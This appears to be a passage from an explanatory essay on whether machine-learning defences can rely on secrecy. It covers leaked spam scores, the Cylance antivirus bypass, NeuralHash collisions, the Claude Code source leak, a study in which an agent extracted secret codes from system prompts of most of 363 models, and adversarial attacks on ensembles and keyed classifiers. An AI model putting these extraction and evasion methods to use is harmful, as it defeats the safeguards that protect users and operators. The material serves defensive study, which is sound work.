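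| "Blocked by keyword list" | Which component fired | Users who want to appeal |
| An error naming a library and its version | What the company built the defence from | Developers who need to fix the error |

A score is particularly informative because it shows an attacker how close each attempt came, whereas a bare refusal is the same for a near miss and a hopeless attempt. The error message may be worse if it names a public model, since anyone can then download that model.

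Proofpoint's email filter wrote spam scores into message headers, the technical lines in an email that mail programs normally hide. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official record of the flaw, states that someone could collect these scores, build a copycat classifier and use it to write emails that the filter would rate more favourably. The researchers didn't need a copy of the model or help from anyone at the company.

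Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It points out that the affected engine detects spam, not malware, that the exposed number is an interim score the product doesn't use directly for blocking, and that the company updates its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also run a newer engine that adjusts its scoring for each recipient in real time.

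Proofpoint's objections concern how much a copy would help, and it doesn't dispute that the headers contained scores. An interim score could still correlate closely with the final decision, and the company gives no figure for the correlation. Its point about the newer engine is stronger, because a copy of an engine that changes for each recipient should go out of date quickly.

Proofpoint mainly recommended rejecting mail for non-existent recipients at the outset, because a mail server further along could otherwise return the message to its sender with the scores attached. It also let customers remove the header, which it said did not affect detection. However, customers mostly used the header to see scoring results in their other systems, so removing it makes those systems harder to debug. A company could instead keep the header on internal mail and remove it from outgoing mail.

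More generally, the service can return only a decision or a wide band such as "low" or "high", and withhold the exact number. It can also add noise, but this doesn't always work. Oksuz and colleagues report one study in which simple changes to explanations altered the accuracy of a model-copying attack by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, a combination of clipping, masking and noise reduced leakage about training data by between 46.5% and 95%, while reducing usefulness by no more than 3.3% on average. The studies tested different attacks, so a defender can't assume that a method that works against one will work against another.

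A uniform refusal uses the same words and status code whichever component blocked the message. It may also need a similar delay, since a quick refusal could reveal that an early check was responsible. This uniformity also leaves users with harmless messages unsure what to do. If a filter mistakes a wedding invitation for spam, the sender can't tell whether to remove a link or complain about a broken classifier. The conflict is even more direct with counterfactuals, because several different suggestions about what to change help both a rejected loan applicant and someone copying the model.

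As a compromise, the company can give each refusal a random reference number. The user quotes it in an appeal, and a reviewer looks up the full record and explains which policy the message appeared to break, without naming the component that blocked it. This takes staff time and makes the reviewers insiders, because they learn details of the defence. It is still better than refusing to hear appeals, because the company also learns from them when its filter blocks harmless messages, such as wedding invitations.

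Logs need their own controls, because a service with uniform refusals may still write every score to a file that many employees can open. For stored explanation reports, Oksuz and colleagues recommend encryption, access limited to those who need it, retention limits and a record of who viewed them. A company can go further by redacting the score or component name before the log reaches a general monitoring tool. The engineer on duty can then see that refusals have doubled, but has to ask someone with more access which check caused it. With short retention, if a customer complains a year later that a filter treated them unfairly, the company may no longer be able to find out what happened.

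### Code that runs on other people's machines

Access controls on a log don't help much when the attacker owns the computer that stores it. Cylance sold an antivirus product that ran a machine-learning detector on customers' computers. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, researchers first read the company's public talks and patent filings. They then turned on verbose logging, a setting that records detailed diagnostic messages, and learned how the product combined several models and scored a file's reputation.

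The researchers, from the firm Skylight Cyber, then found properties of files that the detector relied on too heavily. In July 2019 they reported that they could alter most known malware so that the product treated it as harmless. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives their success rate as about 85% of the malicious files tested, and Cylance's figure as 50%. CERT considered the required effort low in either case. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances.

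BlackBerry added controls against tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It fixed the scoring on its own servers first and promised an update for customers' machines within days. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published technique but doubted that it would stop similar ones, because attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features.

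The detector relied too heavily on a few features, and the log made this weakness easier to find. Removing verbose logging would have slowed the researchers down, though nobody measured by how much. It would also have slowed down customers trying to work out why the product had quarantined a legitimate program.

In 2021 Apple planned to have iPhones compare photos bound for its iCloud storage with a database of known child abuse images. The matching used NeuralHash, a neural network that turns each picture into a short code, or hash, that should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture. Apple (2021) included the detector's algorithm, match threshold and matching code in the operating system so that outside researchers could check that phones compared photos with that database and nothing else.

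Schneier (2021), in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, noted on 18 August that the algorithm was already in iOS 14.3 and that somebody had found a collision, two images with the same hash. This raised the worry that people could make innocent pictures match the database. Apple's plan allowed for this. An account would need about 30 matches before Apple could see anything, a second, independent hash on Apple's servers would check the matching pictures, and human reviewers would look at what remained. Apple did not identify the server-side hash in its document.

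I would be a mistake to read this as a failure to keep a secret.

The blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that Apple's claims about verifiability depended on people being able to reverse-engineer the program. If Apple had successfully hidden the algorithm, users would have had to take its word for what their phones were scanning for.

Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security, so the server-side checks never faced a real attack, but NeuralHash stayed on the devices. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) extracted it from an iPhone and searched for collisions among unaltered photographs. In theory, a hash of that length should require about $2^{48}$ (281 trillion) evaluations before two pictures collide by chance, but they found several collisions among photographs of faces after only $2^{16}$ (65,536). Their method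 requires only the ability to run the function, so keeping the design secret would not have removed this weakness. Keeping the function on a server would at least have let Apple limit the number of evaluations.

Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that security researcher Chaofan Shou found the code on 31 March 2026 in version 2.1.88 of a public software package. The package included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code companies usually release to the original. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's cloud storage. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and denied that the exposure was a security breach.

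The leaked code was for the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other tools, and did not include the model's weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that the harness also provides important guardrails, which makes the leak relevant to defences. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, told her that such details could help sophisticated attackers work around safeguards, but she reports no case of this happening. She also reports that an early version of the same tool had exposed its code in February 2025.

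Anthropic withdrew the package promptly, but by then users had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It is therefore more useful to check a package before release. A script can compare the package with a list of permitted files and stop the release if it finds anything else. Developers then have to update the list whenever they add a file, but this takes little work. They can keep the source map internally for debugging.

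Publishing such code need not be a disaster. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI releases parts of its comparable harness on purpose. If a guardrail works only while nobody has read its code, the company should replace it anyway, and a planned release is a better way to find that out than a packaging error.

If a check depends on secrecy, the company can run it on its own servers. Outsiders then see only the results, and the company can change a component without waiting for customers to install an update, as BlackBerry did with its cloud scoring. But customers have to send their data to the server, the check fails without a connection, and outside researchers can no longer inspect it. A mixed design like Apple's keeps part of the system open to inspection and follows it with a second, independent check, which the public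 has to trust without being able to inspect.

### Instructions given to language models

Developers often control a language model with a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's messages. The prompt may set out the model's role, the topics it must refuse and the tools it can use. Some developers use the prompt as a defence and assume that users can't read it.

Training teaches models to give the system prompt priority over user messages, but models receive both as one stream of text, and nothing in the architecture enforces the priority. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports on a project called Nevan, which tested how often this priority fails in 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an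 order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code through ordinary user messages.

A capture counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply, so nobody had to judge whether a partial leak mattered. The test software hid the code from the agent, which learned only whether it had succeeded. The researchers removed each model from the queue after its first capture and concentrated on the rest.

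The agent captured the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 50 answered without revealing it, and the researchers discarded 17 that they couldn't test, for instance because they produced only audio. Without those 17, the share is 86%. The agent also succeeded with four models released after the researchers had fixed the list, which brings the total to 300. In one unattended stretch of about five and a half hours, it captured the code from 59 models for the first time.

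These figures show that secrets in system prompts are unsafe across a wide range of models, including cheap and specialised ones that security researchers rarely test. They don't show how easily a particular model leaks, because one success was enough to count as a leak and the number of attempts varied. The code was also meaningless, and the study didn't test whether models would be less likely to reveal something labelled as a bank password. The 50 models that didn't reveal the code aren't necessarily secure, since attempts that the agent didn't make might have succeeded.

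Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a study of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT, in which 92.2% were vulnerable to having their system prompts extracted. They also list public collections of prompts taken from more than 30 commercial AI products. A developer who writes a filter's rules into a prompt should therefore expect strangers to read them.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. According to the guidance, disclosure of the prompt isn't the real risk. For example, a bank's chatbot might have instructions to allow transactions of up to $5,000 a day. A customer who reads the prompt gains nothing if the bank's payment software enforces that limit. If only the chatbot enforces it, the bank has a problem even if nobody sees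 the prompt, because users can discover many of a system's restrictions by using the system.

The fix is to keep passwords and similar values in systems that the model can't read, and to enforce important rules in ordinary software outside it. This works well for a spending limit but less well for a rule against offensive content, because ordinary software can't judge what is offensive. OWASP recommends an independent system that inspects the model's output, but such a system will often be another learned filter, with thresholds and components that can also leak. It also takes time to run and makes mistakes. Unlike a rule in a prompt, though, it gives the company a record of which check blocked a reply, which may make debugging and appeals easier.

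### Components that other people also have

Companies rarely build every part of a defence themselves. They adapt a public base model, install an open filter model or buy a vendor's product. An attacker with the same component can test inputs on a private copy, without query limits or alerts, so the company sees only the final attempt.

Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm behind PhotoDNA, its tool for recognising known illegal images. However, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel explain that several leaks have given researchers code that computes the hash for any picture. They used this code to find pairs of different pictures with nearly identical hashes, and confirmed that the results hold for the version now in use. They quote a European Commission report that more than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA. These organisations all depend on the same secret algorithm, and none of them can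 keep it secret or replace it alone.

Replacing the hash function would also be slow. The organisations compare pictures with stored hashes, which would not work with a new function, so someone who lawfully holds the original images would have to hash them all again. According to Apple, only one non-governmental organisation in the United States may legally hold them.

The attacker's copy doesn't have to be exact. CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, the Luxembourg computer incident centre's copy of the catalogue, notes that organisations often train open-source architectures on their own private data. Someone who learns which architecture a company used, for example from its staff's research papers, can build a more realistic stand-in. In a case that PromptRiskDB copies from ATLAS, researchers used a stand-in for a vendor's malware detector to produce files, most of which also got past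 the real one. This is one of the few pieces of evidence about transfer that come from malware detection rather than images.

An ensemble built from public models may be much less secret than its owner thinks, even if they chose the members secretly. If a defender picks three of the ten most popular public models, there are only 120 possible combinations. An attacker doesn't even need to know which one the defender chose, because an input that fools all ten models also fools any three of them. Such an input is harder to make than one that fools a single model, so the ensemble still offers some protection.

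CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action* recommends that companies limit what they publish about their machine-learning systems, and even consider whether to withhold researchers' names and department structures. This would have made the Cylance researchers' background reading harder. Publishing less also makes it harder to recruit, obtain patents and let outsiders check the company's claims, and it doesn't protect a component that an attacker can guess.

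Modifying the component privately is more promising. A company can train a public model further on its own data, replace some of its layers or combine it with a model that nobody else has. The attacker's copy then differs from the deployed model, so fewer of the inputs rehearsed on that copy should work. But the malware case shows that differences don't guarantee protection, so the company has to test its modified version against attacks built on the public original. The company also takes on work that the component's maintainers used to do. When they fix a flaw, it must decide whether the fix applies to its version, and other users' bug reports may no longer describe its system. Auditors who know the public model will need access to the private one.

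A company that buys a finished product usually can't modify it. An attacker may be able to buy it too, and a weakness found in one copy can probably be exploited against every customer unless the vendor gives each a different key. But a shared product also lets a single repair reach everyone. Cylance's patch installed automatically on machines connected to the company's service within days of the disclosure, whereas a firm with a private detector would have had to discover and fix the problem alone.

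Customers can also put a different kind of check in front of the product. The CERT Coordination Center advised Cylance's users to add detection at the network, web proxy or mail server, and it told developers to keep traditional methods such as signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning. An attacker who has practised against one product must then also get past a check they haven't tested. The extra layer adds its own false alarms, and when a harmless file disappears, support staff have two systems to investigate.

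## Hidden design and secret keys

Wei and Liu measured how much protection their defence, XEnsemble, loses as an attacker learns its composition. XEnsemble cleans inputs and uses several models that check one another. Wei and Liu told a simulated attacker progressively more about the checking models and recorded the defence success rate, the share of attack images that the system either classified correctly or flagged.

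### What a leak cost XEnsemble

The protected model was a DenseNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Five ResNets, a different type of network, served as verifying models. The defence used teams of four models, either fixed or redrawn at random for every query. Wei and Liu left out the cleaning step, so the experiment tests only the models.

The attacker used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to an image that makes a model choose a particular wrong class. Its three versions measure the change by the number of altered pixels, the overall distance between the original and altered images, or the largest change to any pixel. Wei and Liu ran each version with the most likely wrong class as the target and again with the least likely, for a total of six attacks.

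| What the attacker knew | Team | Average defence success rate | Range over the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protected model only | Not stated | 96.2% | 91% to 100% |
| Also two of the five verifying models | Redrawn for every query | 84.2% | 74% to 94% |
| Also two of the five verifying models | Fixed | 60.5% | 47% to 78% |
| The protected model and all five verifying models | Redrawn or fixed | 0% | 0% |

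When two models leaked, the defence's performance fell by 12 percentage points with a redrawn team and by almost 36 with a fixed one. When the attacker knew all the models, every attack image received a wrong label and raised no alert.

Some of these attacks take minutes per image, so Wei and Liu used only the first 100 test images that the protected model classified correctly. With a sample this small, chance alone can move a success rate near 60% by about ten points in either direction. The drop to zero is far too large for chance to explain, but the two middle figures are less certain, especially as Wei and Liu reported results for only one pair of leaked models.

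The gap between those two figures also overstates the benefit of redrawing the team. The attacker knew models in the fixed team itself, but in the redrawn case the known models were in the wider pool, and any particular team might not include them. If a team consisted of the protected model and three of the five verifying models, only three of the ten possible teams would contain both leaked models. A fixed team without the leaked models might therefore have done at least as well as a random one.

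Even with full knowledge, the attack became more expensive. Compared with the same attacks on the unprotected model, it needed between 29% and 64% more distortion on the paper's basic measure, and between 28% and 57% more on a measure weighted towards what people notice. It also took between 13% and 135% longer. The slowest version needed about seven and a half minutes per image and the fastest about 12 seconds. (The label on these cost figures mentions seven verifying models, although the experiment had five, so they may come from a slightly different run.)

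Waiting seven minutes for an image won't discourage many attackers. The extra distortion could matter more, because the experiment set no firm limit on it, and some of the images might not have counted as successes under a strict one.

Wei and Liu call the results encouraging, given that they tested a small pool without the cleaning step or the diversity ranking that XEnsemble normally uses to pick its teams. They conjecture that a larger pool would make attacks significantly more demanding, and that adding new models over time would turn a fully informed attacker back into a partly informed one. They tested neither idea. Their measurements give the first some support, but making attacks more demanding falls far short of restoring the defence's success rate. Adding models over time requires a steady supply of accurate new ones that the attacker can't guess. The five verifying models came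 from Keras, a public software library, so an attacker could have found them without any leak.

### Why random selection failed

Redrawing the team for every query didn't help at all in the last row, because an image that fools every model in the pool also fools any team drawn from it.

The search for such an image is only slightly harder than an ordinary attack. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, used a version of it against a group of classifiers. Their attack minimises

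$$\lVert x'-x \rVert^2 + c \sum_{j} J(F_j(x'), t).$$

The first term is the distortion. In the second, $J$ measures how far classifier $F_j$ is from choosing the attacker's class $t$, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of fooling the classifiers relative to keeping the change small. At each step, the gradient of the sum gives a direction for fooling the classifiers as a group. If one classifier still gives the right answer, its term stays large, so the next steps move towards fooling it too.

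A defender can't detect this weakness from transfer rates. In Wei and Liu's transfer tests, images aimed at the least likely class seldom fooled the verifying models, yet the joint attack fooled all of them every time. A low transfer rate means that an image made for one model rarely fools another by accident. It doesn't show that the models are independent enough to withstand an attack designed to fool them all together.

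He and colleagues had already asked in 2017 whether several weak defences could add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each:

- feature squeezing, which classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a copy smoothed with a median filter, and flags the image if the predictions differ too much;
- an ensemble of specialists, in which a general classifier votes with others that each know only some of the classes;
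- three detectors that different researchers had developed separately, with an alert if any one of them fired.

He and colleagues found a successful attack on both feature squeezing and the specialists for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, fooling the two squeezing methods together took only 23.3% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. Fooling the specialists took 81.2% more than fooling a single undefended classifier, and fooling the three detectors together took about 60% more than fooling an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. They describe the distortion as imperceptible for both the specialists and the three detectors.

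They suggest transfer as one reason why combining the detectors helped so little. An image built to pass one detector also passed another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. But the joint attack beat even the pairs with low transfer. The experiments were small, with about 100 images per dataset, and the defences are old, so the percentages shouldn't guide a design today. XEnsemble's results three years later confirm that the method of attack still works.

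Language-model defences have had similar trouble. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of the 12.

### The shared-attack rate

A secret choice between versions of a defence is useful only if the versions fail on different inputs. Suppose $k$ is the secret, such as the membership of a team, and $F_k$ is the version of the defence that it selects. For a natural input $x$, define the shared-attack rate as

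$$\alpha(x) = \max_{x' \,:\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \; \Pr_k\left[F_k \text{ misclassifies } x' \text{ without flagging it}\right].$$

$\alpha$ is the largest probability, over the secret $k$, that a single permitted input $x'$ fools the defence. The attacker knows how the defence works and how it chooses $k$, but must choose $x'$ before learning $k$. If the defence has ten equally likely versions and the best single input fools seven of them, $\alpha$ is 0.7. In XEnsemble's last row, $\alpha$ was 1 for every image tested, at the distortion the attack used.

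For classifiers that never flag anything, the average of $\alpha(x)$ over natural inputs is what Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) call adversarial risk in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. (They use $\alpha$ for the probability of picking each classifier.) They explain how much a random choice can achieve and why it usually achieves less.

The number of possible secrets is a poor guide to how hard a secret is to guess. Ten models can form $2^{10} - 10 - 1 = 1{,}013$ different teams of two or more. If all of them are equally likely, the choice of team has $\log_2 1013$, or about 10, bits of entropy, compared with 128 for a typical encryption key. XEnsemble would have fewer than 10 bits, because it keeps only the teams that rank highest for diversity, and anyone with the ten models could compute the same ranking.

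Adding bits to the secret wouldn't necessarily help. For example, a defence could rotate every image by a secret angle, chosen from a billion values between zero and a thousandth of a degree. This secret has about 30 bits, but it is worthless because the billion rotated copies of an image are practically identical, and an attack that works on one will work on nearly all of them.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's bounds show this more generally. If an attacker can always fool each of $N$ versions separately, the average shared-attack rate when a version is chosen at random can be anywhere from $1/N$ to 1. For 1,013 versions, the range is about 0.1% to 100%. The lower figure would require versions with no weakness in common, which seems very unlikely for teams that share most of their members.

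Choosing between classifiers at random can help in principle. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, a 2021 paper, gives a small example with points on a line, which the attacker can move by at most 1. If the defender uses either of two simple classifiers alone, the attacker can make it misclassify every point. But a point at zero has to move left to fool one classifier and right to fool the other, so if the defender picks between them by tossing a coin, the attack on that point works only half the time. The overall error rate under attack falls from 1 to 3/4.

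For two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag give the exact condition. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier separately. Let $p$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either of them, but not both with the same change. A random choice beats the better classifier if and only if $p > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. The best choice is then a fair coin, which gives a risk of

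$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p).$$

Suppose an attacker can fool each classifier on 60% of inputs, and $p$ is 20%. The coin reduces the risk to 50%. If $p$ is zero, the risk stays at 60% however unpredictable the coin is. If the second classifier is much weaker, with a risk of 90%, the defender does better by always using the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large $p$ is very difficult to achieve in practice, because attacks transfer.

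*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proved that a suitable random mixture of classifiers can outperform any single fixed classifier in the worst case, and proposed a way to build one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then showed that the usual attack overstated the robustness of such mixtures. Under a better attack, they were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models. The 2020 proof still holds, but the defence proposed with it paired a fairly robust classifier with one that an attacker could always fool, which makes the condition on $p$ very hard to meet.

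A measured value of $\alpha$ is a lower bound, because it reflects only the attacks somebody tried. A low value may mean that the defender used a weak attack.

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained better mixtures by building each new model against attacks on the existing ones. On CIFAR-10, under an attack designed for random ensembles with a budget of 8/255, a mixture of five small networks had 47.35% accuracy, compared with 41.99% for a single adversarially trained network. Two larger types of network gained 3.7 and 3.4 points. These gains require no extra computation at the time of use, because only one model runs per query, but they are modest. For the small networks, the error rate under attack was still almost 53%, while the theoretical minimum was about 12%.

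### Kerckhoffs's argument

If the versions of a defence fail on different inputs, the owner can publish the method and keep only the choice of version secret. This arrangement follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm can stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. The argument has three premises, and each needs care when applied to learned systems instead of encryption.

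**Designs leak** through departing engineers, debugging files shipped with products, and error messages that name libraries. A filter that two people build and use for a week may well stay secret, but the risk grows with the number of people and copies involved, and the owner often can't tell whether a leak has happened. XEnsemble's middle rows also show that a partial leak can do a great deal of damage.

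**Designs are slow to replace.** If XEnsemble's full composition leaks, the company using it has to find or train other models that are about as accurate, check how they behave together and test them against new attacks. Replacing PhotoDNA, the tool for recognising illegal images, would mean hashing the original pictures again. Some parts of a design, such as a threshold, are quick to change, but if only those change, most of what an attacker learned still applies.

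A computer can generate a new encryption key in a fraction of a second, and the new key works as well as the old one. A machine-learning defence allows such quick replacement only if its designers built it to. If the secret is part of what a model learned during training, replacing it means retraining the model.

If all three premises are true, an owner who relies on a secret design will eventually face an attacker who knows it, and won't have a replacement ready. It's therefore better to rely on a secret key, because the owner can recover from a leak by changing the key.

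Encryption also relies on the key making a difference, so that a message encrypted under one key is useless to someone who holds another. Machine-learning defences don't automatically have this property. Every version of an image classifier has to label ordinary horses as horses, so the owner trains all the versions for the same task, usually on similar data. The versions then tend to make the same mistakes, which an attacker can exploit without knowing the key. XEnsemble, for example, fell to 0% even though it drew its teams at random.

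Under this argument, a defence should be tested against a fully informed attacker, but its design need not be published, and obscurity may still deter some attackers in practice. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand an uninformed one, but the reverse doesn't hold. XEnsemble, for example, scored 96.2% against an attacker who knew only the protected model and 0% against one who also knew the rest of the defence.

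### Conditions for a usable secret

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it can justify doing so. They say the secret should generally have at least two properties. It must be easy to replace, with an efficient way to generate a new one after a leak. It must also be non-extractable, meaning that someone who queries the system can't learn anything about it.

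These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since XEnsemble meets them. It picks a new random team for every query, so the secret is easy to replace and an attacker gains nothing by learning which team judged the last image. The defence failed because one image fooled all the teams. A usable secret must also ensure that no shared attack exists, or at least that $\alpha$ is low enough for the purpose. How low depends partly on how often an attacker can try, since even an attack that works one time in ten will probably succeed after enough attempts.

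Non-extractability and a low $\alpha$ are in tension when the secret stays fixed. For $\alpha$ to be low, the versions must respond differently to some inputs, and an attacker can use those inputs to identify which version is running. With 1,013 versions, each answer of "flagged" or "not flagged" can at best rule out half the remaining candidates, so ten well-chosen queries could be enough to identify the right one. Finding queries that split the candidates so evenly may be hard, but ten is few enough to worry a defender.

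Encryption avoids the problem because recovering the key from the outputs would take an impractical amount of computation. A secret choice between a few models has no similar protection. A defender can instead draw new random values for every input, so that each answer reveals only values that the system will not reuse. Carlini and colleagues give such values as an example of a legitimate secret, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. The defence still needs a low $\alpha$.

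### Five candidate secrets

Defenders have proposed or relied on many kinds of secret. The table applies the three conditions to five of them, assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except the secret.

| Secret | Easy to replace? | Hard to extract? | No shared attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed offset added to the outputs | Yes | No | No |
| A hidden threshold | Only within a narrow range | No | No |
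| Secret training data | No | Partly | Usually no |
| Model weights | No, if it means retraining | Partly | Usually no |
| Ensemble membership | Yes, within the existing pool | Only if the team keeps changing | Not in XEnsemble |

Carlini and colleagues give a fixed offset as an example of a bad secret. The owner picks one random vector and adds it to the scores of every input. For example, if the model gives a picture 2.0 for "horse" and 1.0 for "bird", the system might report 2.3 and 0.6. Anyone with a copy of the model can subtract its scores from the reported ones and find the offset, 0.3 and −0.4, after a single query. This would be slower if the system returned only the winning class. The attacker can also ignore the offset and push the score for "bird" so far ahead that no small offset could reverse the result. A large offset might prevent that but would also mislabel ordinary pictures.

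An attacker who can compute the suspicion score can easily find a hidden threshold. If the malware detector flags files above 0.7, the attacker can submit a file that scores 0.5, which passes, then one that scores 0.75, which doesn't, and keep halving the interval. After ten answers, the attacker knows the threshold to within about a thousandth. The owner can move the threshold, but not far without harming accuracy.

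An attacker can often avoid the search, because a file that scores far below 0.7 will pass under any sensible threshold. In a similar attack on feature squeezing, He and colleagues produced CIFAR-10 images with an average suspicion score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for genuine images. Keeping the threshold secret could hardly have helped, because one low enough to catch the average attack image would also have flagged a genuine image with an average score.

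**Secret training data** makes a poor key. It takes a long time to collect and label, so it fails the first condition badly. Queries may reveal something about individual records, but an attacker who wants to fool the model has little need for those records. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, recount earlier findings that adversarial examples transfer even between networks with different training samples, and that an attacker can train a substitute on artificial inputs labelled by the target. Private data can still improve accuracy, and the people in it may have a right to privacy.

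**Model weights** come closer to working. A developer can train the same architecture on the same data from a new random starting point and get different weights each time. Zhou and colleagues used a pool of such networks. They gave the attacker perfect knowledge of one network and used another, chosen at random, to make the prediction. They also tried adding small random noise to the weights of a single trained network, which takes much less computation than retraining. They report that this improved accuracy under attack by as much as 74.2%.

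Zhou and colleagues state that this figure assumes an attacker who changes the image as little as possible. An image that only just crosses one network's boundary between two classes may well be classified correctly by a network with a slightly different boundary. The advantage shrinks if the attacker changes the image more. They also say that their scheme depends on keeping some networks secret and on the networks' boundaries differing greatly. Their attacker studies one network at a time, so the experiment measures transfer and can't show how low $\alpha$ is.

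Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 experiments provide a better estimate. For comparison with their own method, they adversarially trained four or five networks from different random starting points and picked between them at random. The attacker knew all of the networks. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.7 to 3.8 points over a single network, depending on the architecture. New random weights evidently change some of a network's mistakes, but most of the attacks still work. A much larger collection of networks might do better, but these results give no reason to think it would make the weights a strong key.

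The owner can quickly change an ensemble's members as long as the pool of candidate models stays secret. If the pool leaks too, the owner has to find new models rather than have a computer pick a new team. An attacker can also identify a fixed team from the images on which its members disagree with other candidates. Redrawing the team prevents this but not the joint attack, for which XEnsemble had no defence. Key-based classifiers try to counter that attack during training by making the model depend on a secret key, so that different keys produce different mistakes.

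## Classifiers with a secret key

To build a key into a classifier, the owner picks a secret value $k$, passes every training image through a transform that $k$ controls, and trains the network on the altered images alone. Once the classifier is in use, the same transform alters each new image before the network sees it. If $t$ is the transform and $f_k$ the network trained with key $k$, the whole classifier is

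$$F_k(x) = f_k(t(x, k)).$$

The owner can publish the transform, the training data and the network's architecture. A network trained with one key performs badly on images altered with another, so an attacker who steals the weights but not the key can't run the classifier properly. Networks trained with different keys also have to make different mistakes. Otherwise, an attacker could train a network with his own key and use it to build attacks that also fool the owner's.

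### One secret order for all the pixels

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) uses one of the simplest possible transforms, a random rearrangement of the pixels. The experiments used greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, showing handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST). The key fixes a random order for the 784 pixels. The owner rearranges every training picture in that order, trains an ordinary network on the results, and rearranges each new picture the same way before classifying it. A rearranged picture looks like static to a person, but the network can still learn from it because the pixel from any given position always moves to the same place. There are $784!$ possible orders, a number with more than 1,900 digits, so an attacker could not try them all.

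The attacker in this work knows the method, the architecture and the data, and can submit pictures and see which class comes back, but he can't see the rearranged picture. Taran and colleagues accept that if he could see it, he could easily find the key, for example by submitting a black picture with one white pixel, seeing where the pixel went, and repeating this for the other positions. They therefore assume that the owner restricts access to the rearranging step, for example by running the classifier on a protected server or chip.

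### Several keys at once

Rearranging the whole picture destroys the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which image networks rely on. Accuracy falls slightly on handwritten digits but greatly on photographs. A follow-up by Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), describes a classifier with several channels, each with its own key and network, whose scores are added together. An attacker then has to cause errors in enough of the networks to change the total.

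They also tried a gentler transform. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine detail, with a number for the strength of each. A channel converts the picture into these numbers, flips the signs of some of them according to its key, and converts the result back into a picture:

$$x \mapsto W^{-1} P_k W x.$$

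Here $W$ is the cosine transform and $P_k$ multiplies each number by 1 or −1. Each channel changes signs in only one of three groups of finer patterns and leaves the broad shading unchanged, so the picture stays recognisable.

Both papers used the first 1,000 test images from each dataset. The table gives accuracy under the three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack that Wei and Liu used on XEnsemble. All three reduced the accuracy of the ordinary classifiers to about zero.

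| Design | Pictures | Ordinary classifier, no attack | Keyed classifier, no attack | Keyed classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permutation (2018) | MNIST | 99.0% | 97.0% | 85.5% to 91.4% |
| One permutation (2018) | Fashion-MNIST | 92.5% | 88.5% | 86.5% to 87.9% |
| One permutation (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 53.0% | 51.6% to 52.6% |
| 25 permutation channels (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 61.0% | 60.2% to 61.0% |
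| 15 sign-flipping channels (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 80.8% | 76.7% to 79.1% |

In the last row, the classifier lost no accuracy on unaltered photographs and very little under attack. However, the attack images appear to have been made using an ordinary classifier with no key. If so, the experiments measure how often an attack transfers from an unprotected network to a keyed one. An attacker who knew the method could have trained their own keyed network and developed attacks against it, which might have worked better.

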